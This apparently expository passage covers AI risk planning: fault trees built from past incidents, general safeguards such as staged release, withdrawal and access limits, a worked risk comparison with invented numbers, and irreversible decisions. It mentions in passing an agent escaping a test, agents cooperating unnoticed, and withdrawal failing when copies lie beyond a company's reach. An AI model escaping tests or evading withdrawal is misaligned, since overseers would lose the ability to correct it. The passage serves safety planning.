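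Records of past incidents can include parts of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as an agent escaping from a test or a warning that didn't reach the people in charge. An analyst can put these parts into a fault tree and ask what else would have had to happen for the harm to be much worse. The records are also biased, because people report what they recognise as a problem. For example, if a company assumes that its agents can't cooperate, its staff may record ten related incidents as ten separate faults.

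### Safeguards against unnamed pathways

All of these remedies will still miss some pathways, so it makes sense to add safeguards that don't depend on predicting them. A company can limit the harm from an unforeseen fault by releasing a model to a small group first, being able to withdraw it quickly, and strictly restricting what an agent can access.

Whether a general safeguard is better than a rule against one decision depends on how much risk comes from unnamed pathways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the named pathways carry a 4 percent risk of harm. A company can either avoid a decision that accounts for three quarters of that risk or adopt a general safeguard that halves the risk from every pathway, named or not. If the unnamed pathways carry a risk of u percent, the remaining risks are approximately

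Avoid the decision: 1 + u

Adopt the general safeguard: (4 + u) / 2

The general safeguard is better than avoiding the decision if u is above 2 percent, so a company should avoid the decision if it is confident in its scenario set and prefer the safeguard if it has probably missed a lot. If u is 4 percent, doing both reduces the total risk from 8 percent to 2.5 percent. Nobody can measure u directly, and capture–recapture estimates the number of missing pathways, not their probability. But if two careful panels produce lists that barely overlap, that is a good reason to think u is substantial.

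General safeguards have drawbacks too. A staged release delays the benefits for most users, and an agent with little access can do less useful work. Safeguards also rest on assumptions. Withdrawing a model works only if somebody notices the harm in time and no copies are beyond the company's reach. Two safeguards that depend on the same monitoring team can fail together, as the emergency cooling systems at Browns Ferry did because their cables ran side by side. Planners can apply assumption-based planning to the safeguards themselves and choose ones that don't all depend on the same assumption.

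Irreversibility is a reason to avoid a decision even when few named pathways depend on it. If a company publishes a model's weights or makes an essential service depend on a model it can't switch off, it loses the ability to correct mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. A fault tree will understate the importance of such decisions because it counts only the harm from pathways it includes. An analyst who ranks decisions by their effect on the tree should therefore require a stronger case before recommending an irreversible one.
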